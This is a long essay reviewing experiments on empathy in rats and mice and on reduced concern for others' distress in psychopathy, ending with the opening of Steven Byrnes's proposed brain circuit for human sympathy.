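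In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food, and found that they pressed it less when each press also shocked a neighbouring rat. Fear could explain this without any reluctance to cause harm, because frightened rats freeze and so press less.

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave rats two levers that delivered equal amounts of food. Once a rat preferred one lever, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat next door. Rats of both sexes then used their preferred lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour. The effect varied between individuals and was stronger in rats that had experienced pain. It disappeared when avoiding the harm meant giving up too much food.

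A choice between levers is better evidence than Church's single lever, because freezing doesn't explain why a rat would come to avoid one lever in particular. The neighbour's distress seems to act as a mild punishment that changes the observer's choices. The rats may still have been sparing themselves an unpleasant experience. "We don't know whether our rats had a selfish or altruistic motivation," Christian Keysers, who worked on the study, said in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*.

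### The trapped cagemate

In the best-known experiment on helping, the observer has to act to end the other's distress. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut one rat in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam free. The free rat could release the trapped one by tipping over the door, which took some force. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway.

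Of the 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door reliably, including all six females. On average they began on about the seventh day. Only 5 of the 40 control rats learned. The control rats had an empty tube, a tube with a toy rat in it, or an empty tube and a free cagemate behind a screen.

The researchers then gave some rats a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The rats opened the two tubes equally quickly, and in about half the trials the freed rat got some of the chocolate. The researchers concluded that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. But a rat could open both tubes in the same session, so it never had to give up one for the other.

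Microphones picked up alarm calls in about 15 percent of recordings made with a trapped rat, compared with 3 to 5 percent of those made with an empty tube or a toy. On the first day, nearly all the calls came from the trapped rat. Because the calls were so infrequent, the researchers thought the free rats were probably not opening the door to stop them. They concluded that rats open the door to end distress, but accepted that the distress might be "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

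### Does the free rat just want company?

A rat that frees its cagemate also gains company, which rats find rewarding. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule out this motive with nine rats that already opened the door reliably. They changed the tube so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena, where the two could not meet. The free rats kept opening the door for about a month when there was a rat inside, but gradually stopped when the tube was empty.

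In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues pointed out that these rats had already learned to associate the door with company. When they ran the stages in a different order, rats that started with the separate arena did not learn to open the door. Rats experienced with the task kept operating the door even when this no longer freed another rat. The trapped rats, once released, often went back into the tube, which suggests they did not find it very distressing.

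Other experiments made rats choose between freeing a trapped rat and doing something else. *Does a rat free a trapped rat due to empathy* describes a maze in which six rats preferred releasing a trapped rat to entering an empty box. When the box held an untrapped rat instead, they chose the two options about equally often. A team at Villanova University later gave 19 rats three options. In the first 12 trials, the rats chose an untrapped rat's company 48 percent of the time, released a trapped rat 30 percent of the time and entered an empty chamber 23 percent of the time. In the second 12 trials, no rat released the trapped rat more often than it chose each of the other options.

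These results are evidence against a strong urge to rescue, but not against emotional contagion, because a rat that catches another's distress might well prefer to sit with a calm animal. Free rats helped less often and more slowly when other researchers gave them a way out of the arena, as they would if they mainly wanted to escape something unpleasant.

Supporters of the helping account have some replies. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats learned to open the door before the test began. They then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube, so rats in the earlier experiments may have mostly needed to learn how the door worked. But a rat looking for company would also open the door faster for a cagemate. The review *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* cites evidence that rats free their partners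 only when the partners are stressed, and that they do so less often after taking a drug that reduces anxiety. A desire for company alone would not obviously explain the drug's effect. However, the effect also suggests that the free rat's own anxiety contributes to helping, which counts against the view that it helps purely for the other's sake.

The two sides also disagree about whether the tube distresses the trapped animal. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, including Silberberg, found that hamsters tended to stay near an open tube and kept entering it even after the researchers had locked them inside (*No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, 2024). But hamsters may like tubes more than rats do, and the alarm calls suggest that at least some trapped rats were distressed on the first day.

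Social contact therefore probably explains much of the door-opening, though distress seems to contribute too. Social contact does not explain the results of the two-lever experiment, because the neighbour was equally close whichever lever the rat pressed.

### Which rats get help

*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rats help strangers. The free rats were all white male Sprague-Dawleys. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which have black markings. A rat counted as an "opener" if it opened the trapped rat's door on at least three days, including two in a row.

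| Trapped rat | Free rat's earlier experience | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley cagemate | Lived with this rat | 6 of 8 |
| Sprague-Dawley stranger | Lived with its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Long-Evans cagemate | Lived with this rat | 5 of 7 |
| Long-Evans stranger | Had never met a Long-Evans rat | 4 of 16 |
| Long-Evans stranger | Had lived with a different Long-Evans rat for about two weeks | 8 of 12 |
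| Long-Evans stranger | Grew up with Long-Evans rats | 5 of 8 |
| Sprague-Dawley stranger | Grew up with Long-Evans rats | 1 of 8 |

Rats helped strangers of a strain they had lived with, and mostly ignored strangers of an unfamiliar one. Living with a single Long-Evans rat for two weeks was enough for rats to help Long-Evans strangers. The last two rows describe Sprague-Dawley rats that the researchers placed with Long-Evans foster mothers within a day or so of birth. As adults, most of these rats helped Long-Evans rats but not other Sprague-Dawley rats. The only one that helped its own strain was also the only one that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened.

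The team's test gives a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the two fostered groups (5 openers of 8 rats versus 1 of 8), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.12. The evidence that familiarity matters is much stronger when all the groups are combined. Around 70 percent of the 47 rats tested with a familiar strain became openers, compared with about 21 percent (5 of 24) of those tested with an unfamiliar one.

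Rats therefore don't seem to inherit knowledge of what their own kind looks or smells like. They learn it from the animals they live with, somewhat as a chick learns what its mother looks like. However, these results don't settle whether rats open the door for company. A rat may simply prefer the company of a familiar strain, and rats that failed to open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out.

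Contagion is less selective than helping. Keysers and Gazzola report that rats readily catch fear from rats of other strains, so a rat that leaves one trapped may still be sensitive to its distress. They suggest that the nucleus accumbens helps determine whether distress leads to helping. It was more active in rats that freed a member of their own strain than in rats that left a member of another strain trapped.

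### Neurons that respond to a rat's own pain and another's

Part of the human cortex called the anterior cingulate becomes active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. A brain scan pools the activity of large numbers of neurons, so it can't show whether the same neurons respond in both cases. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from individual neurons in rats to find out.

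Each rat watched another rat receive foot shocks. In other sessions, the observer received painful pulses from a heat laser or heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks. The team used a laser instead of shocks because shocking the observer would have disrupted the recording. They could follow 84 neurons through all three conditions.

Of these neurons, 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Twenty-five of them also responded to the laser but not the tone, 11 to the tone but not the laser, 3 to both, and 20 to neither. By chance, only about 3 of the 59 should have responded to the laser. The overlap was therefore mostly with the rat's own pain (the laser) and not with fear in general (the tone). The comparison is imperfect because the tone session took place a day later, and the electrodes could have lost track of some neurons overnight.

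The researchers also trained a decoder, a program that estimated from the neurons' activity how strong the other rat's shock was. The same decoder could estimate the strength of the laser applied to the observer without further training, with a correlation of 0.66. A decoder trained on the laser could not estimate the other rat's shocks unless the team restricted it to the 11 neurons that had responded to both and had enough trials to use. So some neurons represent a rat's own pain and another's similarly, but many that signal its own pain carry little information about another's.

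To test whether the cingulate matters for behaviour, the team injected six rats with a drug that temporarily silenced it and eight others with salt water. The rats with a silenced cingulate froze much less than the others when another rat received shocks. They froze as much as the others when they heard the tone, so they could still feel fear and move normally enough to show it. But the drug silences every neuron nearby, so the experiment does not show that the neurons with shared responses are the ones responsible.

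Silencing the same region in the two-lever experiment made the rats less reluctant to shock a neighbour, but they could still adapt their behaviour in other ways. This makes it more likely that contagion and the reluctance to cause harm are connected, and that a rat avoids the lever at least partly because the other rat's pain activates some of the circuits for its own pain.

Signals from the cingulate seem to have different effects depending on which brain area they reach. In 2021 Monique Smith, Naoyuki Asada and Robert Malenka found that healthy mice became more sensitive to pain after a short time with mice in pain. Mice that spent time with a partner on morphine became less sensitive. Using light to interfere with the pathway from the cingulate to the nucleus accumbens disrupted both effects. Picking up another mouse's fear depended instead on a pathway from the cingulate to the amygdala.

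The accumbens is important for reward, but these results concern sensitivity to pain and don't show that the mice found their partner's pain unpleasant. The evidence that a rat's own reward signal responds to another rat's reward is also weak. Keysers and Gazzola cite an experiment in which rats released dopamine in the accumbens when they saw another rat receive a reward, but the release was significant only on the first trial.

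### Comforting and tending

Mice also groom other mice that are upset, which helps calm them. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu and colleagues found that mice did this after their partner had experienced any of several kinds of stress, and that the smell of a stressed mouse could prompt grooming. Neurons in the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, responded differently to stressed and unstressed partners. The team identified a group of these neurons that promotes grooming through a connection to the medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus that is also involved in parental care.

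Innate circuitry has a more direct role in this circuit than in the cingulate experiments. Genes could in principle specify a response to the smell of a stressed animal, although the experiment does not show that they do. How mice help also depends on the problem. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) notes that mice groom various parts of a stressed animal's body but lick an injured animal's wound.

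In 2025 several teams reported that mice also tend animals that have lost consciousness. Wenjian Sun and colleagues found that a mouse placed with an anaesthetised or dead partner first sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. Mice did this more to familiar partners, and stopped when the partner began to move. These actions opened the partner's airway and helped it recover sooner. The response required oxytocin. A second team, including Wu, linked similar behaviour to the medial amygdala. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* traced the waking effect to a connection between the tongue and the brain.

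A mouse that pulls an unresponsive partner's tongue can wake it without intending to. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, warns against assuming that mice are trying to revive their partner just because the behaviour looks like first aid. The mouse might instead be investigating an animal that has stopped responding, and do so more forcefully the longer it gets no reaction.

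Emotional contagion is a poor explanation for this behaviour because an anaesthetised mouse doesn't squeal or show any fear. A motionless partner may upset the other mouse, but that mouse wouldn't be sharing its partner's state.

### What triggers the fear?

A rat could be born afraid of squeals, much as a gull chick is born ready to peck at a red spot, or it could learn from its own experience that squealing goes with pain. *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (Atsak, Orre and colleagues, 2011) compared female rats that had received a few shocks with others that had received none. Each then watched a cagemate get five shocks in a different kind of chamber.

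Only rats that had been shocked themselves froze significantly more when another rat was shocked than they had beforehand. Fear of the equipment's sound alone doesn't explain this, because these rats didn't freeze more when the machine ran with a plastic floor protecting the other rat. Their reaction also affected the rats being shocked, which froze more when the rat watching them had experienced shocks.

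Mice show a similar pattern, but not in every experiment. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition* found that mice froze at another's shocks only if they had received similar ones the day before. An earlier experiment, which used stronger and more frequent shocks, found freezing even in mice without that experience. Perhaps intense distress triggers an innate response, while milder distress triggers only a learned one. Or perhaps no laboratory mouse is completely inexperienced. Atsak and colleagues note that even their rats that received no shocks had been flown from the United States and handled by strangers, and may have squealed at the time.

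Several cues can spread fear. Recorded squeals make rats freeze, an opaque screen between two animals makes fear spread less, and the smell of a stressed animal makes fear worse. Rats also freeze when a recording of another rat moving around suddenly goes silent, as the sound would if that rat had frozen.

The evidence on ultrasonic alarm calls is mixed. When Atsak and colleagues played recorded calls to rats, the rats froze no more than they did at a lower-pitched control sound, though other researchers have reported an effect. When they played the full recording, including the sounds people can hear, rats with experience of shocks froze more than those without. In Carrillo and colleagues' recordings, the cingulate responded most in the first second after a shock, when the other rat squealed and jumped, but the ultrasonic calls also came at other times.

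Both teams suggest that a rat learns what these sounds mean by hearing itself. When it is shocked, it feels pain as it hears its own squeal, and it comes to associate the two. It also hears its own footsteps stop when it freezes. Another rat's squeal can later trigger the same fear because it sounds similar.

The teams have in mind a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, but a predictor like the one in the spider example would form the same link. Suppose the weight on "squeal" starts at zero, each shock sends an innate signal of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Four shocks, the number that Atsak's rats received in their first training session, raise the weight to 0.94. A neighbour's squeal then produces a forecast of 0.94 if the learned model uses one feature for all squeals, but zero if it uses separate features for the rat's own squeals and those of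 other rats.

This would largely solve Turner's problem for contagion, because genes would need to supply only the rat's own response to pain and its tendency to squeal, and nothing about other rats. Mothers respond to pup calls partly through a more specialised circuit, so rodents may use both methods.

The simple rule also predicts that the fear will fade. Each time the rat hears a neighbour squeal and feels no pain, the weight halves, falling to 0.03 after five squeals. In the cingulate, the responses to another rat's shocks and to the tone shrank over the trials, while the response to the laser did not. We would expect this if the first two depend on learned forecasts and the laser causes real pain. But Atsak's rats froze about as much after the fifth shock as after the first. Their innate circuitry may have responded to the fear itself as confirmation, so that the fear kept reinforcing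 itself, as the flinch does.

Carrillo and colleagues propose a way to test whether rats learn to fear squeals by hearing their own. Their laser hurt the rats without making them squeal as they do when shocked. If the fear is learned this way, rats that have felt the laser should react less to another rat's shock than rats that have been shocked themselves. If the fear is innate and earlier pain only makes rats more fearful in general, the two groups should react about equally.

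## Psychopathy: when another's distress carries little cost

Rats use a lever less once it starts to shock their neighbour, so they seem to find the neighbour's distress unpleasant. People with psychopathy appear to be less bothered by the distress of others. Many of them can work out what other people think and feel, yet they hurt others to get money, sex or status and show little guilt afterwards. If they understand distress as well as anyone else does, understanding it is not enough to make a person care about it.

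### How researchers measure it

*The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) describes psychopathy as a developmental disorder that combines reduced guilt, empathy and attachment with antisocial behaviour and poor self-control. Many conditions make people more likely to lash out when provoked, but psychopathy also makes them more likely to use violence as a means to an end, as a mugger does.

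The standard measure for adults is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An interviewer scores a person on 20 items, such as lack of remorse and manipulation, for a total between 0 and 40. Most people would score 4 or 5, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30, according to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025). The diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder is much broader because it depends mainly on behaviour. Only about a third of people with that diagnosis also meet the criteria for psychopathy.

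In children, researchers measure callous-unemotional traits, meaning shallow emotions and a lack of guilt and empathy. The most common questionnaire, the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, has 24 statements that the child or a caregiver rates from 0 to 3. Agreeing with one of them, "I am concerned about the feelings of others", lowers the score. Because the questionnaire asks about concern for others, a high score is not independent evidence that a child is unmoved by others' distress. Many of the studies also use ordinary children. Of the 297 studies covered by *Reference Values of the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Youth Populations*, 159 used samples from the general community.

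### Blair's two models

In 1995 Blair proposed that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism". Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission, as a dog does by exposing its throat. Blair suggested that human signs of distress, such as crying or a sad face, have a similar effect. A child who hits another and sees him cry feels bad and stops. After this happens enough times, just thinking about hitting makes the child feel bad.

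Blair tested the model using the distinction between harmful acts and breaches of convention, which children draw from about the age of three. Children will often accept unconventional clothes if no rule forbids them, but they are less willing to accept hitting on those terms. The model predicts that someone who had never been troubled by others' distress would not draw this distinction. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopathic group drew it much less clearly. They rated breaches of convention as seriously as harmful acts, although the model might suggest that they would take harm lightly. Blair suspected that they wanted to appear reformed.

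In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced the incentive to exaggerate by telling 109 inmates how many of the acts on a list other people considered wrong even without a rule. Inmates with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as accurately as the rest. They may therefore know the difference, which weakens the original test but fits the idea that they lack a feeling rather than knowledge.

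By 2007, Blair had proposed that this learning happens in the amygdala. When a child harms someone, the temporal cortex represents the act. The victim's fear or sadness is unpleasant for the child, much like a punishment, and the amygdala links the act to that unpleasantness. The next time the child thinks of the act, the amygdala responds to the idea alone and signals the expected unpleasantness to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that represents how good or bad an outcome would be. In psychopathy, the amygdala responds weakly to the victim's distress, so the idea of harming people never becomes very unpleasant.

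This is close to Byrnes's predictor, with the harmful act as the learned feature and the victim's distress as the source of the teaching signal. But Blair assumes that healthy people are predisposed to find distress unpleasant, and doesn't explain how the brain recognises distress. A cry or a wide-eyed face might be simple enough for an innate template, but a letter from a defrauded pensioner is too complex for one.

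A child with a weak teaching signal could still know as much about hitting as other children do, including that the victim will cry, that a teacher will be angry and that the victim might hit back. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, report that psychopaths did well on complex tests of inferring other people's thoughts but showed no bodily arousal at signs of distress.

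The model also predicts that such a child will be hard to teach by pointing out a victim's feelings. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* (2003), Blair cites research that fits this prediction. Warm, empathy-based parenting was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, including those with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. There was no apparent association in children with conduct disorder who also had the emotional traits of psychopathy.

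The weakness might not be limited to other people's distress, however. A psychopathic sex offender in prison was asked why he had not felt for his victims. He replied that they were frightened but that he didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". Blair reports that people with psychopathy have severe difficulty learning from unpleasant events in general. If so, a victim's distress may be one of many punishments from which they learn little.

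### Skin responses, faces and brain scans

In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners while measuring their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a rough measure of arousal. The psychopathic group responded less than the other prisoners to pictures of people in distress but about as much to threatening pictures, so their reduced response did not extend to everything unpleasant.

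Across many later experiments, the average effect is modest. The preprint *Multilevel meta-analyses of emotional processing deficits associated with callous-unemotional (CU) traits* reports a correlation of −0.22 between these traits and reactions to others' distress. The traits therefore account for about 5 percent of the variation in people's reactions (the square of the correlation). The correlation did not depend on age or sex.

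Other experiments ask people to name the emotion on a face. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 20 studies, Abigail Marsh and Blair found that antisocial groups had a specific difficulty with fearful faces, which could not be explained just by fear being hard to recognise. This seemed to support Blair's model, because damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain also makes fearful faces hard to recognise. But many antisocial people are not psychopathic, and *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* points out that the same meta-analysis found no difference between psychopathic and non-psychopathic groups.

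Later reviews found a less specific difference linked to psychopathy. Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, in *Not just fear and sadness*, combined 26 studies with 1,376 participants and concluded that the difficulty in recognizing expressions extends across emotions and to voices as well as faces. The 2025 meta-analysis of adults covered 13 studies and found a gap of 0.24 standard deviations between people with low and high psychopathy scores (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). With a gap that size, about 60 percent of people with low scores would do better than the average person with a high score.

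Callous-unemotional traits correlate only weakly with recognising distress (−0.10, or 1 percent of the variation), and this correlation shrinks with age. Their correlation with emotional reactions to distress does not. The preprint therefore suggests that weak emotional reactions come first and delay learning to recognise emotions. Age differences between samples can't establish this order, but they do suggest that recognition isn't the main problem.

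Some groups show larger differences. Among boys with conduct disorder, those with high psychopathic traits were worse at recognising fear, sadness and surprise than those with low traits, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.37 (*Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents*). But *Psychopathy traits and their link to emotion recognition impairments in conduct disorder* (2025) found that various psychopathic traits contribute to this difficulty, so callousness alone may not explain it.

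Marsh and colleagues scanned 36 children and adolescents as they looked at faces. The amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the 12 with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits than in 12 healthy children and 12 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. *Involving Parents in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* reports that activity in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was also less closely correlated in the callous-unemotional group. Blair's model would predict both results.

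These findings look less decisive when compared with a larger set of scans. When researchers pooled 23 experiments on 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without, the right amygdala responded less to fearful faces and other negative pictures in the group with conduct problems. But the size of the response was not related to callous-unemotional traits. A weak amygdala response may go with antisocial behaviour in general, or the traits may have varied too little between samples for the analysis to detect a link.

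### Does the child look at the eyes?

Fear shows mainly in the eyes, so a child who doesn't look at them may miss it. In 2006 Mark Dadds and colleagues tested this in a community sample of boys. *Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports that callous-unemotional traits correlated at −0.36 with accuracy in recognizing fearful faces when the boys could look wherever they liked. The correlation disappeared (0.05) when the researchers told the boys to look at the eyes, and returned (−0.24) when they told the boys to look at the mouth. In a later experiment, boys with high levels of these traits looked at the eyes less often and for shorter periods.

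The same instruction helped SM, a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides. She rarely looked at people's eyes, but recognised fear normally when researchers told her to look there (*Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*). Part of the amygdala's role may therefore be to direct attention to the eyes. If so, weak attention to the eyes and a weak amygdala are the same fault. *Emotional recognition in children and adolescents with callous-unemotional trait* (Moreno-Albalat and Sánchez, 2025) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies. Many linked the difficulty in recognising emotions to attention, but the review did not rule out other causes.

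Dadds's experiment shows that the boys could name fear once they saw it, but not that they minded it. Maretti's *Psychopathy and aggression* describes a 2009 experiment that comes closer to showing this. An opponent's distress usually fails to restrain aggression in children with psychopathic traits, but it did restrain them when it was made more obvious. This suggests that distress can still affect their behaviour if they notice it.

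Joseph Newman's broader theory of attention holds that people with psychopathy concentrate on a goal and overlook whatever is irrelevant to it. A robber would notice the victim's fear only if it affected the robbery. In *Recognition of facial affect in psychopathic offenders*, Glass and Newman (2006) gave 111 offenders a face recognition task under two conditions that directed their attention differently. They expected psychopathic offenders to do worse when asked to identify the emotion on a particular face, but the groups were equally accurate. This result fits poorly with Blair's model, and it also left no deficit for attention to explain.

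### Why different faults can look the same

The learning rule from the spider example shows why it is hard to tell a weak teaching signal from a failure of attention. Suppose a child's learned model has a feature for "hitting someone", whose weight starts at zero. Each time the child hits someone and registers the victim's distress, the innate circuitry sends a penalty signal of 1. The weight is the penalty the child predicts when thinking of hitting someone.

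| Child | Signal after each act | Learning rate | Forecast cost after 5 acts | After 50 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Responds weakly to distress | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Notices distress one time in five | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 on average | 0.20 on average |
| Learns slowly from anything unpleasant | 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

After five acts, the last three children would look much alike to a parent or psychologist, but different things would help them. If an adult makes sure the inattentive child sees the victim's face, five more acts raise the forecast to about 0.97. The child with a weak response stays at 0.2 no matter how often the adult points out the face, and the slow learner mostly needs more practice.

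A treatment that directs attention to distress is therefore a partial test of where the fault lies. Dadds and colleagues reported in 2012 that teaching young people to look at the eyes improved their social behaviour and their recognition of fear and sadness. The trial *Impact VR* (2025) randomly assigned 110 people aged 10 to 17 with conduct disorder to two programmes. One group had four 25-minute virtual reality sessions in which they identified emotions, practised controlling their own and dealt with simulated conflicts. The other had a single 25-minute slideshow on recognising emotions from the eyes and mouth.

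Caregivers rated the virtual-reality group's callous-unemotional traits an average of 7.5 points lower than the other group's over the two follow-ups, on a scale that runs to 72 points (0.62 standard deviations). The participants' own ratings were about the same in both groups right after treatment, but 6.5 points lower in the virtual-reality group three months after the trial began (0.70 standard deviations). This is a large change for less than two hours of training. But caregivers probably knew which programme their child was in, since most of the sessions took place at home. The virtual-reality group also got four times as much training as the other group.

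The trial also doesn't show which component worked. Both groups learned where to look, so attention to faces alone doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. There was no significant difference in proactive aggression, the planned aggression that psychopathy is known for. But participants had reported so little of it beforehand that there was hardly any room for improvement.

### Vicarious responses on request

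Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group as they watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers showed the clips again and asked the participants to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, they touched and slapped the participants' own hands in the scanner to find the brain regions that responded to those sensations.

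The offenders with psychopathy had weaker vicarious responses than the control group when they watched without being asked to empathise, in brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. The difference almost disappeared when they tried to empathise. Gazzola told Medical Xpress (*Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, 2013) that psychopathy may be a "reduced propensity to empathize" in people who still have the capacity. This could explain how someone can understand a victim well enough to charm him and then hurt him without discomfort.

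On this view, the teaching signal is available but usually inactive. It would have little effect on what a person learns from harming others, because nobody asks them to empathize at the time. But the evidence has weaknesses. Everyone first watched the clips without instructions, so the effect of being asked to empathize is mixed up with the effect of seeing the clips again. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* also cautions that inferring empathy from brain activity alone is somewhat speculative. Vividly imagining a slap could activate a person's brain regions for touch even if they didn't mind that someone else received it.

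Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, got a different result from 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. The prisoners looked at pictures of bodily injuries and imagined the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. High scorers responded fairly typically when they imagined their own pain. When they imagined another person's pain, more callous prisoners had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings.

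The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether deliberate effort restores the response. Decety's is better evidence of the effect of psychopathy itself, because its sample was much larger and it compared prisoners with other prisoners. The psychopathic prisoners in that study also responded normally when they imagined their own injuries, which suggests that they do find some things unpleasant.

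The motivation account has some behavioural support. Mayer, Jusyte and colleagues (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, had violent offenders and a control group divide money between themselves and another person. Both groups became substantially more generous after the researchers encouraged them to feel empathy. But offenders with higher psychopathy scores still reported less empathy, and a person can share money because the situation calls for it, without feeling empathy.

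### Small effects and selective reporting

Sceptics doubt that psychopathy involves a consistent deficit for these accounts to explain. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the review articles that summarised them. The reviews cited a significantly smaller proportion of null findings than the original studies reported. They therefore make psychopathic brains seem to differ from others more consistently than the studies found.

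Their analysis covered scans of the size and shape of brain areas, so it doesn't directly undermine the work on skin responses or brain activity. Those findings are also mixed. Only 13 of the 33 studies in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* found that people with psychopathic traits recognised emotions less accurately. Six of the seven studies of brain activity found weaker responses, but seven is a small number, and null results are less likely to be published. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared 21 offenders with psychopathy to 43 without, and found moderate evidence that fearful faces affected the two groups' response times no differently.

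Some results are the opposite of what several of these theories predict. In one experiment, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes had stronger responses than other people in the insula and the cingulate, which those theories expect to be underactive. In another, violent offenders with higher psychopathy scores had stronger amygdala responses when learning that certain cues were paired with unpleasant events, but those cues did less to hold them back from acting (*Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*).

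If that last result is right, the brain can learn to predict a bad outcome, but the prediction may have little influence on what the person chooses. In the table's terms, a person could have a forecast of 1 for hitting someone and do it anyway. A stronger teaching signal would not help. However, the experiment used artificial cues, not another person's suffering.

Averages may also hide the fact that people reach similar scores for different reasons. Northam and Dadds (2020) reviewed evidence that children with callous-unemotional traits don't always respond weakly to emotion. One child might miss the cue, another might see it and feel little, and a third might feel it and act regardless. Pooling them would produce the small and inconsistent effects that sceptics point to, even if each child had a serious problem. But nobody has reliably sorted children into such groups, and until someone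 does, this explanation could excuse almost any failure to replicate.

### Understanding without concern

Whatever the average, one person who accurately models other people's distress but is unmoved by it would be enough to show that understanding does not guarantee concern. Blair and Morton's participants come close, because they inferred other people's thoughts well but showed no bodily response to distress.

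Other evidence suggests that their understanding may have been incomplete. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse at working out what others think, want and feel. The result held for thoughts as well as feelings. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers a partial explanation. People with high psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are explicitly asked to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when they are not. They may have an adequate learned model but seldom use it.

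Low concern could also cause poor understanding. Someone who isn't affected by other people's distress has less reason to pay attention to it, and so gets less practice at recognising it. A correlation between the two therefore cannot show that better understanding would have produced concern.

A test of inferring thoughts also doesn't measure whether someone understands how unpleasant a feeling is. The offender who had not found fear unpleasant could predict that his victims would be frightened and describe their state correctly, but he may have lacked this understanding as well as concern. Decety's prisoners are a better example of understanding without concern, because they seemed to find their own pain as bad as other people find theirs.

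People with psychopathy also pursue money and status, which people have to learn to recognise. Their brains can evidently attach value to some abstract concepts, even if not to another person's suffering. This is hard to explain if value follows automatically from a good enough learned model, but it doesn't show what is missing. The experiments on psychopathy are consistent with either a weak innate circuit dedicated to sympathy or a failure in an ordinary process that would produce empathy by default in most people.

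## A proposed brain circuit for human sympathy

Steven Byrnes has proposed an innate circuit that would make a friend's happiness feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. Someone with a weak version of this circuit might understand another person's distress without being much bothered by it. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that empathy can arise without a dedicated circuit, because a brain that learns to predict its own pain will also respond to other people's pain. Millidge sees psychopathy as a broader fault in how the brain links feelings to learned concepts.

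Byrnes first published his hypothesis in 2024 and revised it in May 2026 as the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He started from a version of Turner's problem, asking how the thought of being insulted comes to trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes has since adapted the hypothesis for artificial systems, but the original, which has four parts, is about the human brain.

### Noticing other people

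The circuit's first component is innate detectors for other people. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have detectors for their own species, because nearly all have innate behaviours towards each other, such as mating, fighting and huddling. In humans, the cues would include voices, the way people walk, and faces, for which newborns seem to have a crude template. Any of these cues would trigger what Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex, a quick, involuntary shift of attention towards the other person.

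The second component is the predictor, which allows the reflex to occur when nobody else is there. Just as one predictor can link the word "spider" to a flinch, another could learn to predict the social attention reflex, and so trigger it when a person merely thinks about a friend.

### Controlling what a predictor learns

A person can look at a swamp while picturing a singer's new dress. Byrnes thinks that the parts of the visual cortex that hold the picture then work independently of the eyes. If a spider runs past, innate circuitry pulls attention back to what the eyes are seeing, and the person's thoughts have to include the spider. Innate circuitry can influence which senses a thought has to match, although it can't choose the thought. This control over attention is half of the third ingredient.

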